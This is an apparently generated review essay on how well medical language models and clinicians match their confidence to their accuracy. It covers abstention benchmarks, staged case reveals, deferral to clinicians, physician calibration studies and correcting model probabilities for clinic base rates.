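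The same researchers also left the questions intact and added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definitive diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence fell only slightly, from 80.9% to 79.8%, and the other models' confidence stayed high too. Tahermazandarani and colleagues count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That seems unfair, because the questions still contained all their facts and GPT-5's accuracy stayed at about 83%, so its confidence should not have changed much either.

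### Deleting a decisive fact

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) deleted facts from the cases. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose removal would make the answer hardest to determine, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then gave models each question with and without the fact, and with and without an option to abstain.

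The researchers measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of plausible options instead of a single answer. A larger set means more uncertainty. They used some of the questions to find the probability cut-off that would keep the right answer in the set 90% of the time, then applied it to the rest. If the cut-off is 20% and the model gives four options probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, the set contains the first two.

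Deleting the fact enlarged the sets only slightly, while adding the option to abstain enlarged them much more. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option itself makes models more uncertain. Part of this effect is probably arithmetic, because the answer key for most of the altered questions still gave the original answer. When a model moved probability to "abstain", that answer became less probable, so the cut-off had to drop to keep including it, and the sets grew.

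Deleting the fact barely lowered accuracy, so its small effect on confidence may be less worrying than it looks. If the models could still find the keyed answer, they had some reason to stay confident. They may have remembered the MedQA questions, but accuracy also held up on the private AMBOSS questions, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The remaining clues and the short list of options may have given the answer away, which wouldn't happen with a patient.

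Human annotators checked a sample and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 altered questions but could still answer the other 11 with confidence. Models from the Qwen family abstained on five of the 38 (13%) and two of the 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues correctly say that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but there is no sign that they abstained more often when they should have. With so few questions, this comparison could have missed a real difference.

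The instructions may also have discouraged abstaining. The basic prompt told the models that only one option was correct and asked them to do their best to select it. A clinic would write a different prompt and might get different behaviour. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, made it abstain slightly less often.

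*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri et al., 2026) introduces another benchmark of this kind, MedQAbstain. According to the summary in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), the benchmark showed that current models often answer even when they have an explicit option to abstain.

### Misleading patterns and conflicting evidence

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions that test whether a model can avoid a wrong answer suggested by a familiar pattern. In one deliberately extreme question, a lethargic patient who has no brain is taking a blood thinner. The drug would normally raise concern about a brain bleed, but this patient can't have one. The right choice is to ask about the lethargy, which may be longstanding. GPT-4o's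 response still included a brain bleed as a possibility.

Fifty-three of the questions offer an option to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66% on the full set, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The top models were overconfident when the researchers measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer over 15 runs. None of the models tested is newer than early 2025, so the scores don't describe current ones.

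The answer key is also open to some doubt, because most of the physicians disagreed with it on 20 questions. Kim and colleagues argue that these questions are sound because DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right or consistently wrong on most of them, but consistent answers don't show that the key is correct.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* separates missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Each of its 45 invented cases describes a patient with either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Some cases are clear, some contain signs of both conditions, and some lack information such as a relative's account or cognitive test results. The study gave GPT-4.1 nano each case in three wordings and asked for a diagnosis, a confidence rating and a separate yes-or-no answer on whether more information was needed.

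When facts were missing, the model's confidence was about five points lower, and its responses included a request for more information in all 45 trials. When the evidence conflicted, its confidence did not fall significantly. In the moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, confidence averaged 72.8% and accuracy was 44.4%.

That last result rests on only nine trials, of which the model got four right. Even if the trials were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, a range that includes 72.8%. They were not independent, because they consisted of three cases, each worded three ways. A newer model, GPT-5.5, made no errors on the cases that had a right answer.

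The more useful result may be that a small model, when required to indicate separately whether it needed more information, requested it in all 45 cases where facts were missing. The Qwen models in MedAbstain, by contrast, seldom abstained instead of answering. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the separate question caused the difference, but a clinic could easily try adding one.

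### Revealing a case in stages

Tests with altered questions compare two versions of a case, but a doctor learns the facts gradually during a consultation. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) turned 583 cases into dialogues or reports. The cases came from MedQA, a synthetic collection called DDXPlus, and MediTOD, a set of doctor–patient conversations. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 first saw a single exchange or sentence, then 20% of the case, 40%, and so on up to 100%. Each time, the model wrote a diagnosis without a list of options. The researchers compared 27 ways of measuring confidence on Llama-3.1 and 11 of them on GPT-4.1.

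Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models saw more of each case. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with it, with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 in all three collections. However, the published p-values are consistent with a correlation across only six averages, one for each amount of information. A high correlation also shows only that confidence and accuracy rose together, not that they matched. If a model's accuracy rose from 10% to 60% in steps of ten points while its confidence rose from 90% to 95% in steps of one, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be overconfident by 80 points at the start and 35 at the end.

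The best measure of confidence on exam questions may not be the best one in a consultation. On the cases made from MedQA, sample consistency was best at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones and stated confidence was poor, much as on ordinary exam questions. But on DDXPlus and MediTOD, stated confidence did better than sample consistency and token probability.

Ren and colleagues suggest why the other methods struggle with free text. In one example, Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it writes in five pieces. It gave the first piece, "Ant", a very low probability, but the remaining pieces were easy to predict once that was written. The average probability over all five was 75%, which hides the low probability of the first. Sample consistency can mislead when a patient mentions only a fever, because the model may answer "flu" every time just because flu is common.

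Ren and colleagues also built MedConf, which checks for missing facts directly. The model makes a diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about it, and lists the symptoms a patient with that disease should have. It then marks each symptom as supported, contradicted or missing, and sets its confidence accordingly. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it diagnosed appendicitis with only 30% confidence because the patient hadn't mentioned other important symptoms. They report that MedConf beat the existing methods on all three collections. On DDXPlus with Llama-3.1, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the existing methods' average.

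### Answering too early or not at all

A staged test can also let the model decide when it has seen enough. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided 1,050 published case reports into about 26 observations each. After each observation, the model could either choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case, or wait for the next observation. To determine when the evidence was sufficient, the researchers had three AI models independently mark the point where the evidence first ruled out the other nine diagnoses, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

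Researchers tested seven models with thinking mode off and on. With thinking off, the models answered before the marked point in 25% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With thinking on, all seven did so in at least 94% of cases. For Qwen3.8-27B, turning thinking on raised the share of early answers from 37% to 94% and lowered accuracy among answered cases from 73% to 37%. Longer reasoning usually helps on exam questions, where all the facts are present, so a good exam score in thinking mode could be a poor guide to how the same model behaves partway through a case.

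A lack of medical knowledge was not the main reason the models answered early. When Feng and colleagues blocked every answer before the marked point, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem. It answered early in only 11% of cases but never answered in 60%. A control system then gave the model reference knowledge and called it a second time to check the evidence for each diagnosis. This cut unanswered cases to 8% and raised accuracy from 34% to 85%, with unanswered cases counted as errors. A clinic would have to test the whole system it plans to use, because the same model can behave very differently in another system.

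Shuffling the observations that came before the marked point also changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Patients with the same illness may describe it in different orders, whereas an exam question gives its facts in only one.

Waiting was easier in this test than it would be in a clinic, because it carried no penalty and the next observation always arrived. With a real patient, somebody has to ask the question or order the scan, so a model that waits also has to specify what information is needed.

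### Asking for more and handing over

Suppose a model is 60% confident that each of two patients has a urinary infection. The first hasn't had a urine test, while the second has had every standard test, with conflicting results. The model should ask for a urine test for the first patient and refer the second to a clinician, but a test with a single option to abstain would count both responses as the same. MedAbstain's instructions to annotators also grouped these responses together, treating abstention as correct if a clinician would defer, request information or order tests.

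Asking the patient another question takes the patient's time and is worthwhile only if the answer could change the diagnosis. Handing the case over uses a clinician's time, so it is worthwhile only if the clinician can do better than the model. If a model hands over every incomplete case, it will fill the clinic's queue with patients who needed one more question. But if it keeps asking, it can delay care for someone who needs a doctor now.

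Yang and Wu took 50 synthetic cases from DDXPlus, covering 49 diseases, and showed models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts in each, for a total of 200 situations. The model could decide on a diagnosis, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not state how much of the case was hidden. If the model asked, it saw a list of the remaining questions, chose one, received the answer from the case record, and then had to decide or defer.

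The three models, 2026 versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when given all the facts, Qwen requested more information in half of the 50 cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. Qwen's requests were not necessarily mistakes or signs of indecision. A clinician given the symptoms and medical history that DDXPlus records might also want a blood test.

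Qwen's questions did little to improve its diagnoses. In 105 situations, Yang and Wu compared giving Qwen the fact it chose with giving it a random fact from the same list. Qwen decided 68% of the time after the chosen fact and 57% after the random one. But its decisions were right 65% of the time after the chosen fact and 67% after the random one. Its questions may have made it more likely to decide without making its decisions more accurate.

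They also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two choices, to decide or to abstain. The counts below follow from their published results:

| Outcome for Qwen | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Coverage | 68.5% | 54% |
| Accepted-case error | 23% | 28% |

With three choices, Qwen decided fewer cases and got a larger share of them wrong. It avoided 14 of the 32 errors it had made with two choices, but it diagnosed only one of those cases correctly and sent the other 13 to a clinician. It also lost 43 diagnoses it had got right with two choices. Separating the acts makes a model's behaviour easier to understand without improving how it chooses between them.

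These numbers may not generalise, because the cases are synthetic, the prompt told the models that they were not providing patient care, and Yang and Wu ran the two-choice comparison only on Qwen. The most important limitation is that DDXPlus gives the right diagnosis for each case but not the right action, so the study can show that models disagree but not which of them is right.

### Committing during a conversation

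In an emergency, a model may have to listen while other people ask the questions. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, used transcripts of 60 simulated ambulance calls and 69 doctor–patient conversations from MediTOD. After every two utterances, the model either named a diagnosis or waited. (They call waiting "defer", but nobody hands the case to a clinician, who is already in charge of it.)

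To test whether the models waited at the right times, the researchers also made them name a diagnosis each time. Waiting counted as right if the forced diagnosis was wrong, and committing counted as right if it was correct. Choosing between the two at random would score 50%. With thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 scored 78% on the ambulance calls and 56% on the doctor–patient conversations, and GPT-6 Sol scored 76% and 57%. Their timing was clearly useful in the ambulance calls but only a little better than chance in the conversations.

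Ge and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, specifically to choose its moment. One part of the training gave it 1 point for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never committing. If $p$ is the chance of being right, then on these points alone committing is better than never committing when

$$p - 4.5(1-p) > -1.5,$$

which means when $p$ is above about 55%. On the Spanish exam, the break-even point was 25%. The trained model scored 79% and 62% on the same measure of timing, slightly better than the two large models, so developers can teach a model when to wait.

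An emergency medical technician read the 60 ambulance transcripts in the same way. The technician's first diagnosis came slightly earlier than the trained model's and was right less often, 68% compared with 75%. By the end of the call, the technician was right 90% of the time and the model 80%. The technician also reviewed the model's behaviour on each call, with the right answers visible, and rated it "helpful" on 35 calls, "harmful" on 20 and "neutral" on five. One technician's opinion is weak evidence, but a third of calls is a lot to rate as harmful. Six of the 25 harmful or neutral ratings were about the timing of the diagnosis.

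### What would count as passing

A convincing test would present each case in full, with a decisive fact deleted, and with an unimportant fact deleted. Before any model was tested, clinicians would record whether the right response to each version was to decide, to ask for more information (and what information), or to hand the case over. Machcha and colleagues had human judgements on 49 altered questions, but only on whether to abstain.

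To pass, a model would have to be calibrated on the incomplete cases separately. If it is right 50% of the time with half the facts, its confidence on those cases should average about 50%, however confident it is on complete cases. It should abstain on nearly all the cases that lack a decisive fact. It should also decide most of the complete cases, because a model that always abstains would get full marks on the incomplete ones. Deleting an unimportant fact or changing the order of the facts should make little difference.

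The facts a model requests should improve its diagnoses more than facts chosen at random would. If no available fact would settle the diagnosis, the model should stop requesting information and hand the case over to a clinician.

The acceptable number of confident errors depends on the harm they could do. To be reasonably sure that a model makes confident errors in no more than 1% of cases with missing information, a clinic would need to test it on about 300 such cases and find no confident errors.

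## How well clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy

Clinicians who receive deferred cases are often unsure too, and they then have to recognise that they need another test or a colleague's opinion. How well they do this also matters for judging models, since it would be odd to reject a model for a fault that doctors share. Most researchers who study this give doctors written cases and ask how sure they are.

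### Four cases and 118 physicians

In a 2013 experiment, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they also chose any further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material.

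The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly, but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell by less than one point, from 7.2 out of ten on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones.

Physicians with higher confidence requested fewer additional tests. They asked for reference material more often on the harder cases, so they may have noticed the difficulty more than their ratings suggest. But a doctor who is wrong and confident is less likely to order the test that would reveal the mistake. This is a concern for deferral because a model will hand clinicians the cases it finds difficult, and many of those will be difficult for them too.

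A rating of 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean that a physician saw a 64% chance of being right. Meyer told CRICO that doctors may never have learned to assess their performance in these terms. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low but I am confident* (2026) adds that physicians can be unsure of the final diagnosis but still highly confident in their approach to the case, so some of Meyer's physicians may have been rating their approach. The small difference between 7.2 and 6.4 is therefore more informative than either number alone.

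### Do doctors know when they need help?

Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, avoided the problem of the scale by asking participants a more practical question, how likely they were to seek help with a case. They wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine each to 72 medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Participants also listed possible diagnoses for each case. The researchers treated a low likelihood of seeking help as confidence, and counted a list as correct if it included the true diagnosis.

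Confidence and correctness agreed in 64% of cases for faculty, 63% for residents and 78% for students, according to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005). Students did best because the cases were far too hard for them and they knew it. From these percentages and the accuracy of each group, it is possible to work out roughly what would happen if each participant kept the confident cases and sought help with the rest:

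| Group | Correct overall | Cases kept | Wrong among cases kept | Correct among cases needing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 50% | 40% | 32% | 38% |
| Residents | 44% | 37% | 41% | 35% |
| Students | 26% | 15% | 37% | 19% |

Experienced internists would have kept 40% of the cases and got about a third of those wrong. That is better than their 50% error rate on all the cases, but few hospitals would accept it from a model. The table's results correspond to AUROCs of 0.64 for faculty, 0.62 for residents and 0.65 for students. These figures are probably a little low, because they reduce a four-point scale to a yes or no. They fall within the range of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 that Bentegeac and colleagues found for models' stated confidence on exam questions. The doctors' cases were too different from those questions to show whether doctors or models are better at judging when they are right,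 but the results do suggest that doctors' confidence is not a high standard to beat.

Friedman and colleagues found more underconfidence than overconfidence. When a faculty internist's confidence and correctness disagreed, the internist was underconfident 64% of the time. This is partly because of how the study defined underconfidence. A doctor who listed the right disease fourth and planned to call a specialist would count as underconfident, even though calling the specialist was sensible. The case summaries also often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis, so it was reasonable to want help.

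Asking clinicians whether they need help may be a better way to measure their confidence than asking how likely they are to be right. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* argues that clinicians normally ask themselves whether they need to check, rather than estimate the probability that they are right. Another study of medical exams, *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, worded its certainty scale in terms of seeking assistance. In that study, even students who scored below the required standard were more often right when they were more certain, though the weakest group did no better at high certainty than at moderate certainty.

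### Comparing doctors with each other

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave 117 internal medicine residents eight written cases each and compared each resident's average confidence with their average accuracy. Differences in accuracy accounted for only 3% of the variation in confidence (R² = 0.03). They concluded that most residents were not well calibrated.

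However, this calculation compares residents with each other, whereas a doctor deciding whether to seek help has to compare one case with another. Suppose that two residents are each right half the time. One gives 80% confidence when right and 60% when wrong, and the other gives 60% when right and 40% when wrong. Both can tell their good diagnoses from their bad ones, but their average confidence is 70% and 50%, so a plot of their averages would show no relationship between confidence and accuracy. With only eight cases per resident, chance also has a large effect on each average, which would weaken any relationship further.

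The same experiment also compared each resident's right and wrong diagnoses. Confidence was 12 percentage points higher when the resident was right (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 15.5). Residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

The R² implies that a hospital's most confident doctor is not necessarily its most accurate, so confidence is a poor basis for choosing who receives deferred cases.

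### X-rays that mislead their readers

The Hebrew news report *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026) describes a larger test, which a team from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital published in *Radiology* in 2026. Twenty-eight radiologists and 50 other medical professionals, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, looked at bone X-rays and decided whether each showed a tumour or normal bone. The test used 48 X-rays of varying difficulty, and the team analysed 2,806 decisions. On the hardest X-rays, about 37% of the decisions were right, while confidence stayed at about 80%.

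Guessing between two possible answers would give an accuracy of about 50%. An accuracy of 37% therefore means that the hardest images misled many readers, rather than just giving them too little information, because a tumour looked like normal bone or normal bone looked like a tumour. Readers then have little reason to doubt themselves, since what they can see supports their answer. GPT-4.1 nano had a similar problem with conflicting evidence in the dementia and depression cases.

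A clinic can expect less from deferral when an image misleads both the model and the radiologist. The model may never defer the image, and if it does, the radiologist may not notice the error.

### Are these tests unfair to doctors?

Meyer's experiment had only two hard cases. With 118 physicians, the 5.8% accuracy is a fairly precise estimate for those two cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often internists fail on difficult patients in general. If 40% of the physicians had got a third hard case right, the average would have risen to about 17%.

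A more serious objection is that researchers choose cases which make doctors look overconfident. Imagine 100 patients for whom a doctor is 80% confident, and suppose the doctor is right about 80 of them and so perfectly calibrated. The other 20 had an unusual disease or misleading symptoms. A researcher looking for interesting cases might take ten of the ordinary patients and ten of the unusual ones. On those 20 cases the doctor would still be 80% confident but only 50% accurate, and would appear badly overconfident. (The objection applies equally to models, whenever researchers test them on questions written to mislead them.)

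*Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to meet both objections. The researchers wrote 60 cases of patients with sudden headaches, based on official guidelines, and had headache specialists check them. Fifty-two French neurologists, emergency physicians and general practitioners decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours and rated their confidence from 50%, for a random choice, to 100%.

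The doctors were right in 78.6% of cases and their average confidence was 87.5%. They were still overconfident, but by only about 9 points, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident individually. In Meyer's experiment, the gap would be 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones if the ratings were percentages. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because choosing between two options is easier than naming a disease. But the choice of cases probably explains much, though not all, of the extreme overconfidence in earlier work.

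Confidence was also slightly higher when the doctors were right, by a median of 4 points. Half of the cases had at least one warning sign, such as fever or a sudden onset, that made them urgent under the guidelines. On average, the doctors judged 8.4 of these 30 patients to be non-urgent. They were about 84% confident in those mistakes, compared with 88% when they correctly judged a patient to be non-urgent. A colleague told only the doctor's judgment and confidence would have had little chance of noticing which of the patients judged non-urgent were in fact urgent.

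The doctors' confidence also did not follow the difficulty of the cases. Median accuracy was 58% on urgent cases with a single warning sign and about 87% on cases with no warning sign or with several, but average confidence hardly differed between the three groups. This result agrees with Meyer's main finding and is based on 60 cases instead of four.

Specialty affected clinicians' errors but not their confidence. Neurologists missed an average of 4.3 of the 30 urgent cases and general practitioners missed 10.6, but neurologists also raised more than twice as many false alarms. A clinic that defers headache cases should therefore measure the errors of the clinicians who will receive them.

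The experiment has its own weaknesses. Half of the patients were urgent cases, which is surely a higher proportion than general practitioners see among people with headaches. Lakhlifi and colleagues also report that the doctors underestimated their total score when they estimated it at the end. That result is hard to accept as published, because the median estimate (83.3%) was higher than the median score (78.3%).

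*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a wider review by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, covers 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. It found limited evidence of good calibration at any level of experience, with some studies reporting underconfidence and others overconfidence. Experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence. Overall, clinicians' confidence seems to separate right diagnoses from wrong ones only weakly, and it often falls too little when cases become harder, but the evidence is too mixed to call doctors overconfident in general.

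### Confidence in hospitals and clinics

Researchers often test clinicians on written cases because they already know the right answers. Of the 77 studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, 44 used written cases and only 13 questioned clinicians about real patients as they worked. Twenty studies did not measure accuracy, mostly because nobody had established what was wrong with the patients. The reviewers also describe a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. If confidence and accuracy both drop in real practice, calibration could get better or worse, and written cases can't show which.

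Hospital notes show how doctors express confidence when no researcher has asked them for a number. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021) examined notes written by doctors below consultant grade for 850 patients admitted through the Royal London Hospital's emergency department in March 2019. The doctors gave a single diagnosis in 420 of the notes and expressed no doubt in 309 of those (74%).

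This does not show that 74% of the doctors were certain. None of them described a single diagnosis as definite or confirmed, and leaving out "probably" may just be a writing habit. Some entries only named a symptom, such as chest pain, or a laboratory result, so there was nothing to doubt. Doctors who were unsure could also list several possibilities, as they did for the other 430 patients, and they expressed uncertainty in 80% of those notes. Across all 850 patients, doctors expressed some doubt in slightly more than half of the notes.

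Chen and colleagues could not link the notes to the final diagnoses, so their study doesn't measure calibration, but it shows that a hospital can't use old records to learn how well its doctors judge their own accuracy. The researchers suggest adding a certainty scale from 1 to 10 beneath the working diagnosis. A hospital that did this before introducing a model, and later recorded the final diagnoses, would have a baseline to compare the model with.

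An older study comes closer to measuring calibration in practice. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) studied physicians at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should change it, and they appeared to take correct account of how common pneumonia was. In the terms used for models, they were miscalibrated but had some of what good discrimination requires.

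Overestimating the chance of a disease is different from being overconfident in a diagnosis, and it can have the opposite effect on testing. A physician who puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% when it is really 5% will order an X-ray that the patient probably doesn't need. The confident physicians in Meyer's study ordered fewer tests. The pneumonia study therefore doesn't confirm that the overconfidence found with written cases also occurs in clinics, though people sometimes call both errors overconfidence.

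Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that the physicians were more likely to order an X-ray and to diagnose pneumonia when they thought it more probable. Most seemed to have a threshold above which they treated the patient as having the disease, but the thresholds differed widely, so two physicians could agree on a patient's chance of pneumonia and still make different decisions. If a model passes on a case with an estimated 40% chance of pneumonia, the decision will depend partly on which physician receives it.

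### Reflection and feedback

If training could make doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, they would handle deferred cases better. One approach is to make them argue against their first impression. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tried this with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil, who diagnosed 12 images of skin conditions. After a first diagnosis, one group listed the features for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other group did a word-search puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence.

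The students who reflected got 49.7% of the final diagnoses right, and the others got 38.4%. Part of this difference arose because the researchers had assigned whole clinical rotations to each group, and the reflecting students started out slightly more accurate. From the first diagnosis to the last, reflection raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but it had no significant effect on confidence or calibration. On the six hardest images, students in both groups were overconfident by more than 30 percentage points.

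Reflection may therefore be worth teaching because it reduces errors, but it did not help these students recognize the errors that remained. It is also unclear whether more time alone would help. Staal's residents spent an average of 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 on incorrect ones, probably because they took longer on cases they found difficult.

Another approach is to give doctors feedback on their accuracy. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, had 69 general practice residents diagnose 12 cases and randomly assigned them to see or not see the correct diagnosis after each one. The residents were right in 42% of cases. Feedback did not significantly improve their calibration, and it made them more underconfident about the diagnoses they got right.

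The average confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, suggest why:

| | Correct diagnoses | Incorrect diagnoses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 6.49 | 5.30 | 1.19 |
| With feedback | 5.90 | 5.11 | 0.79 |

Residents became less confident after seeing their mistakes, but their confidence fell more for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. If anything, their confidence became less useful for deciding when to seek help. Similarly, researchers could lower the confidence of the models in the section on exam questions to a more accurate level without making it better at identifying errors.

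Kuhn and colleagues describe an earlier trial that did find that feedback improved calibration. They suggest that, because its cases were easy, the participants may simply have learned that they were usually right and given high confidence ratings from then on. That would improve calibration on easy cases but be dangerous on hard ones. Kuhn and colleagues think that feedback on the reasoning as well as the result might work better. For now, a hospital shouldn't count on a short training course to make its doctors recognise their errors in deferred cases.

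### Exam scores and patients' outcomes

One argument for trusting exams does not depend on confidence. Researchers in the United States have linked doctors' higher scores on the internal medicine board exam to somewhat fewer deaths and readmissions among their hospital patients. This might suggest that models' exam scores would predict patient outcomes too.

The doctors in such comparisons have all been through medical school and years of supervised work, in which they examined patients, watched illnesses develop and had seniors correct their mistakes. Among doctors with this background, a higher score may reflect wider knowledge or more careful work, and either could help patients. But someone without the background wouldn't necessarily be safe with the same score. Similarly, among people who have passed a practical driving test, those with better theory marks might have fewer accidents,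 but that wouldn't justify giving a licence to someone who had taken only the theory test.

A model's score may also owe something to contamination, or to patterns in how examiners write questions, and neither would help with a patient.

Doctors' board scores, which have been linked to patient deaths, measure how many questions a doctor answers correctly. Knowing which answers are doubtful is a different ability, and the two can develop separately. Aiyer and colleagues describe a study in which medical students' calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on tests of medical knowledge. The link between board scores and deaths is therefore no evidence that good calibration on an exam makes a doctor or a model safer.

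To find out whether exam scores predict a model's performance with patients, researchers would need to test many models with different exam scores on the same patients. In the small comparison by Alaa and colleagues, the model with the better exam score did worse on the hospital notes, so it isn't safe to assume that a higher score means better performance.

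## Correcting for a different mix of patients

A model can be well calibrated on an exam and overconfident in a clinic without changing at all. A calibration result describes one particular set of cases, and a clinic's patients are a different set. They can differ from exam cases in three ways:

- A disease may be much rarer among the patients than it is among exam answers.
- Patients with the same disease may have less typical symptoms, which makes them harder to diagnose.
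- Clinicians may record findings in other words than exam writers use, or leave them out.

A formula can correct for different base rates if the clinic knows them. Correcting for harder cases or poorer records requires data from the clinic's own patients.

### When a disease is rarer in the clinic

Suppose 1,000 exam cases describe the same complaint, and a certain disease is the right answer in 400 of them. A blood test is abnormal in 60% of the cases with the disease and 10% of the cases without it. In the clinic, these percentages are the same, but only 4% of patients with the complaint have the disease.

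| | Exam | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases with the disease | 400 | 40 |
| Abnormal test, disease present | 240 | 24 |
| Abnormal test, disease absent | 60 | 96 |
| Chance of disease after an abnormal test | 80% | 20% |

A model that is 80% confident a patient has the disease after an abnormal test is perfectly calibrated on the exam, but in the clinic only 20% of patients with an abnormal test have the disease. If the clinic accepts every diagnosis the model makes with 80% confidence, four out of five will be wrong.

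Doctors do the same calculation with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Here it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

$$\text{Exam: } \frac{0.40}{0.60}\times 6 = 4, \text{ or } 80\% \qquad\qquad \text{Clinic: } \frac{0.04}{0.96}\times 6 = 0.25, \text{ or } 20\%$$

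The likelihood ratio is the same in both places because the disease causes the abnormal test, and it does so just as often when fewer people have it. Van Amsterdam (2024) generalizes this argument in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. A diagnostic model infers a cause from its effects, so a change in how common the disease is alters the model's calibration but not its discrimination, which is its ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A model that predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol infers an effect from its causes, so an older group of patients changes its discrimination but not its calibration.

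The evidence for the diagnostic half of this argument is thin. Van Amsterdam tested the argument against 1,170 later validations of 342 cardiovascular models and found, as expected, that discrimination varied more for models that predict the future than for diagnostic models, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models.

The argument also doesn't apply to the AUROC that matters for deferral, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than sick patients from healthy ones. Of the 700 exam cases with a normal test, 540 are free of the disease, so the model answers "no disease" with 77% confidence. Its AUROC for right against wrong answers is 0.52 on the exam. In the clinic it falls to 0.08 because most of the wrong answers are now the ones with 80% confidence, so a clinic that deferred the least confident cases would keep the answers most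 likely to be wrong.

### Correcting for a known base rate

The correction, which Saerens and colleagues described in 2002, multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. *Shift Happens* (2021) writes it as

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, P_{\text{new}}(y)/P_{\text{old}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} P_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, P_{\text{new}}(y')/P_{\text{old}}(y')}$$

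where $y$ is a diagnosis and $x$ is what the model knows about the patient. In the example, the disease's 80% is multiplied by 0.04/0.40 and becomes 0.08, while the other 20% is multiplied by 0.96/0.60 and becomes 0.32. The disease's share of the total is 0.08/0.40, or 20%.

The correction can change the answer as well as the confidence. Here the most probable answer after an abnormal test becomes "no disease", and the AUROC for right against wrong answers rises to 0.75. (A 20% chance of a serious disease is still a good reason to investigate, so a clinic can't simply act on the most probable answer.)

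With more than two diagnoses, the formula needs a probability for each. Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain a 70% chance of a clot in the lung, 20% of pneumonia and 10% of a strained muscle. If these diagnoses make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the exam answers but 4%, 26% and 70% of the clinic's patients, the corrected figures are 15%, 36% and 49%, so the strained muscle goes from least likely to most likely. A model that reports only "clot in the lung, 70%" doesn't provide enough information for this calculation.

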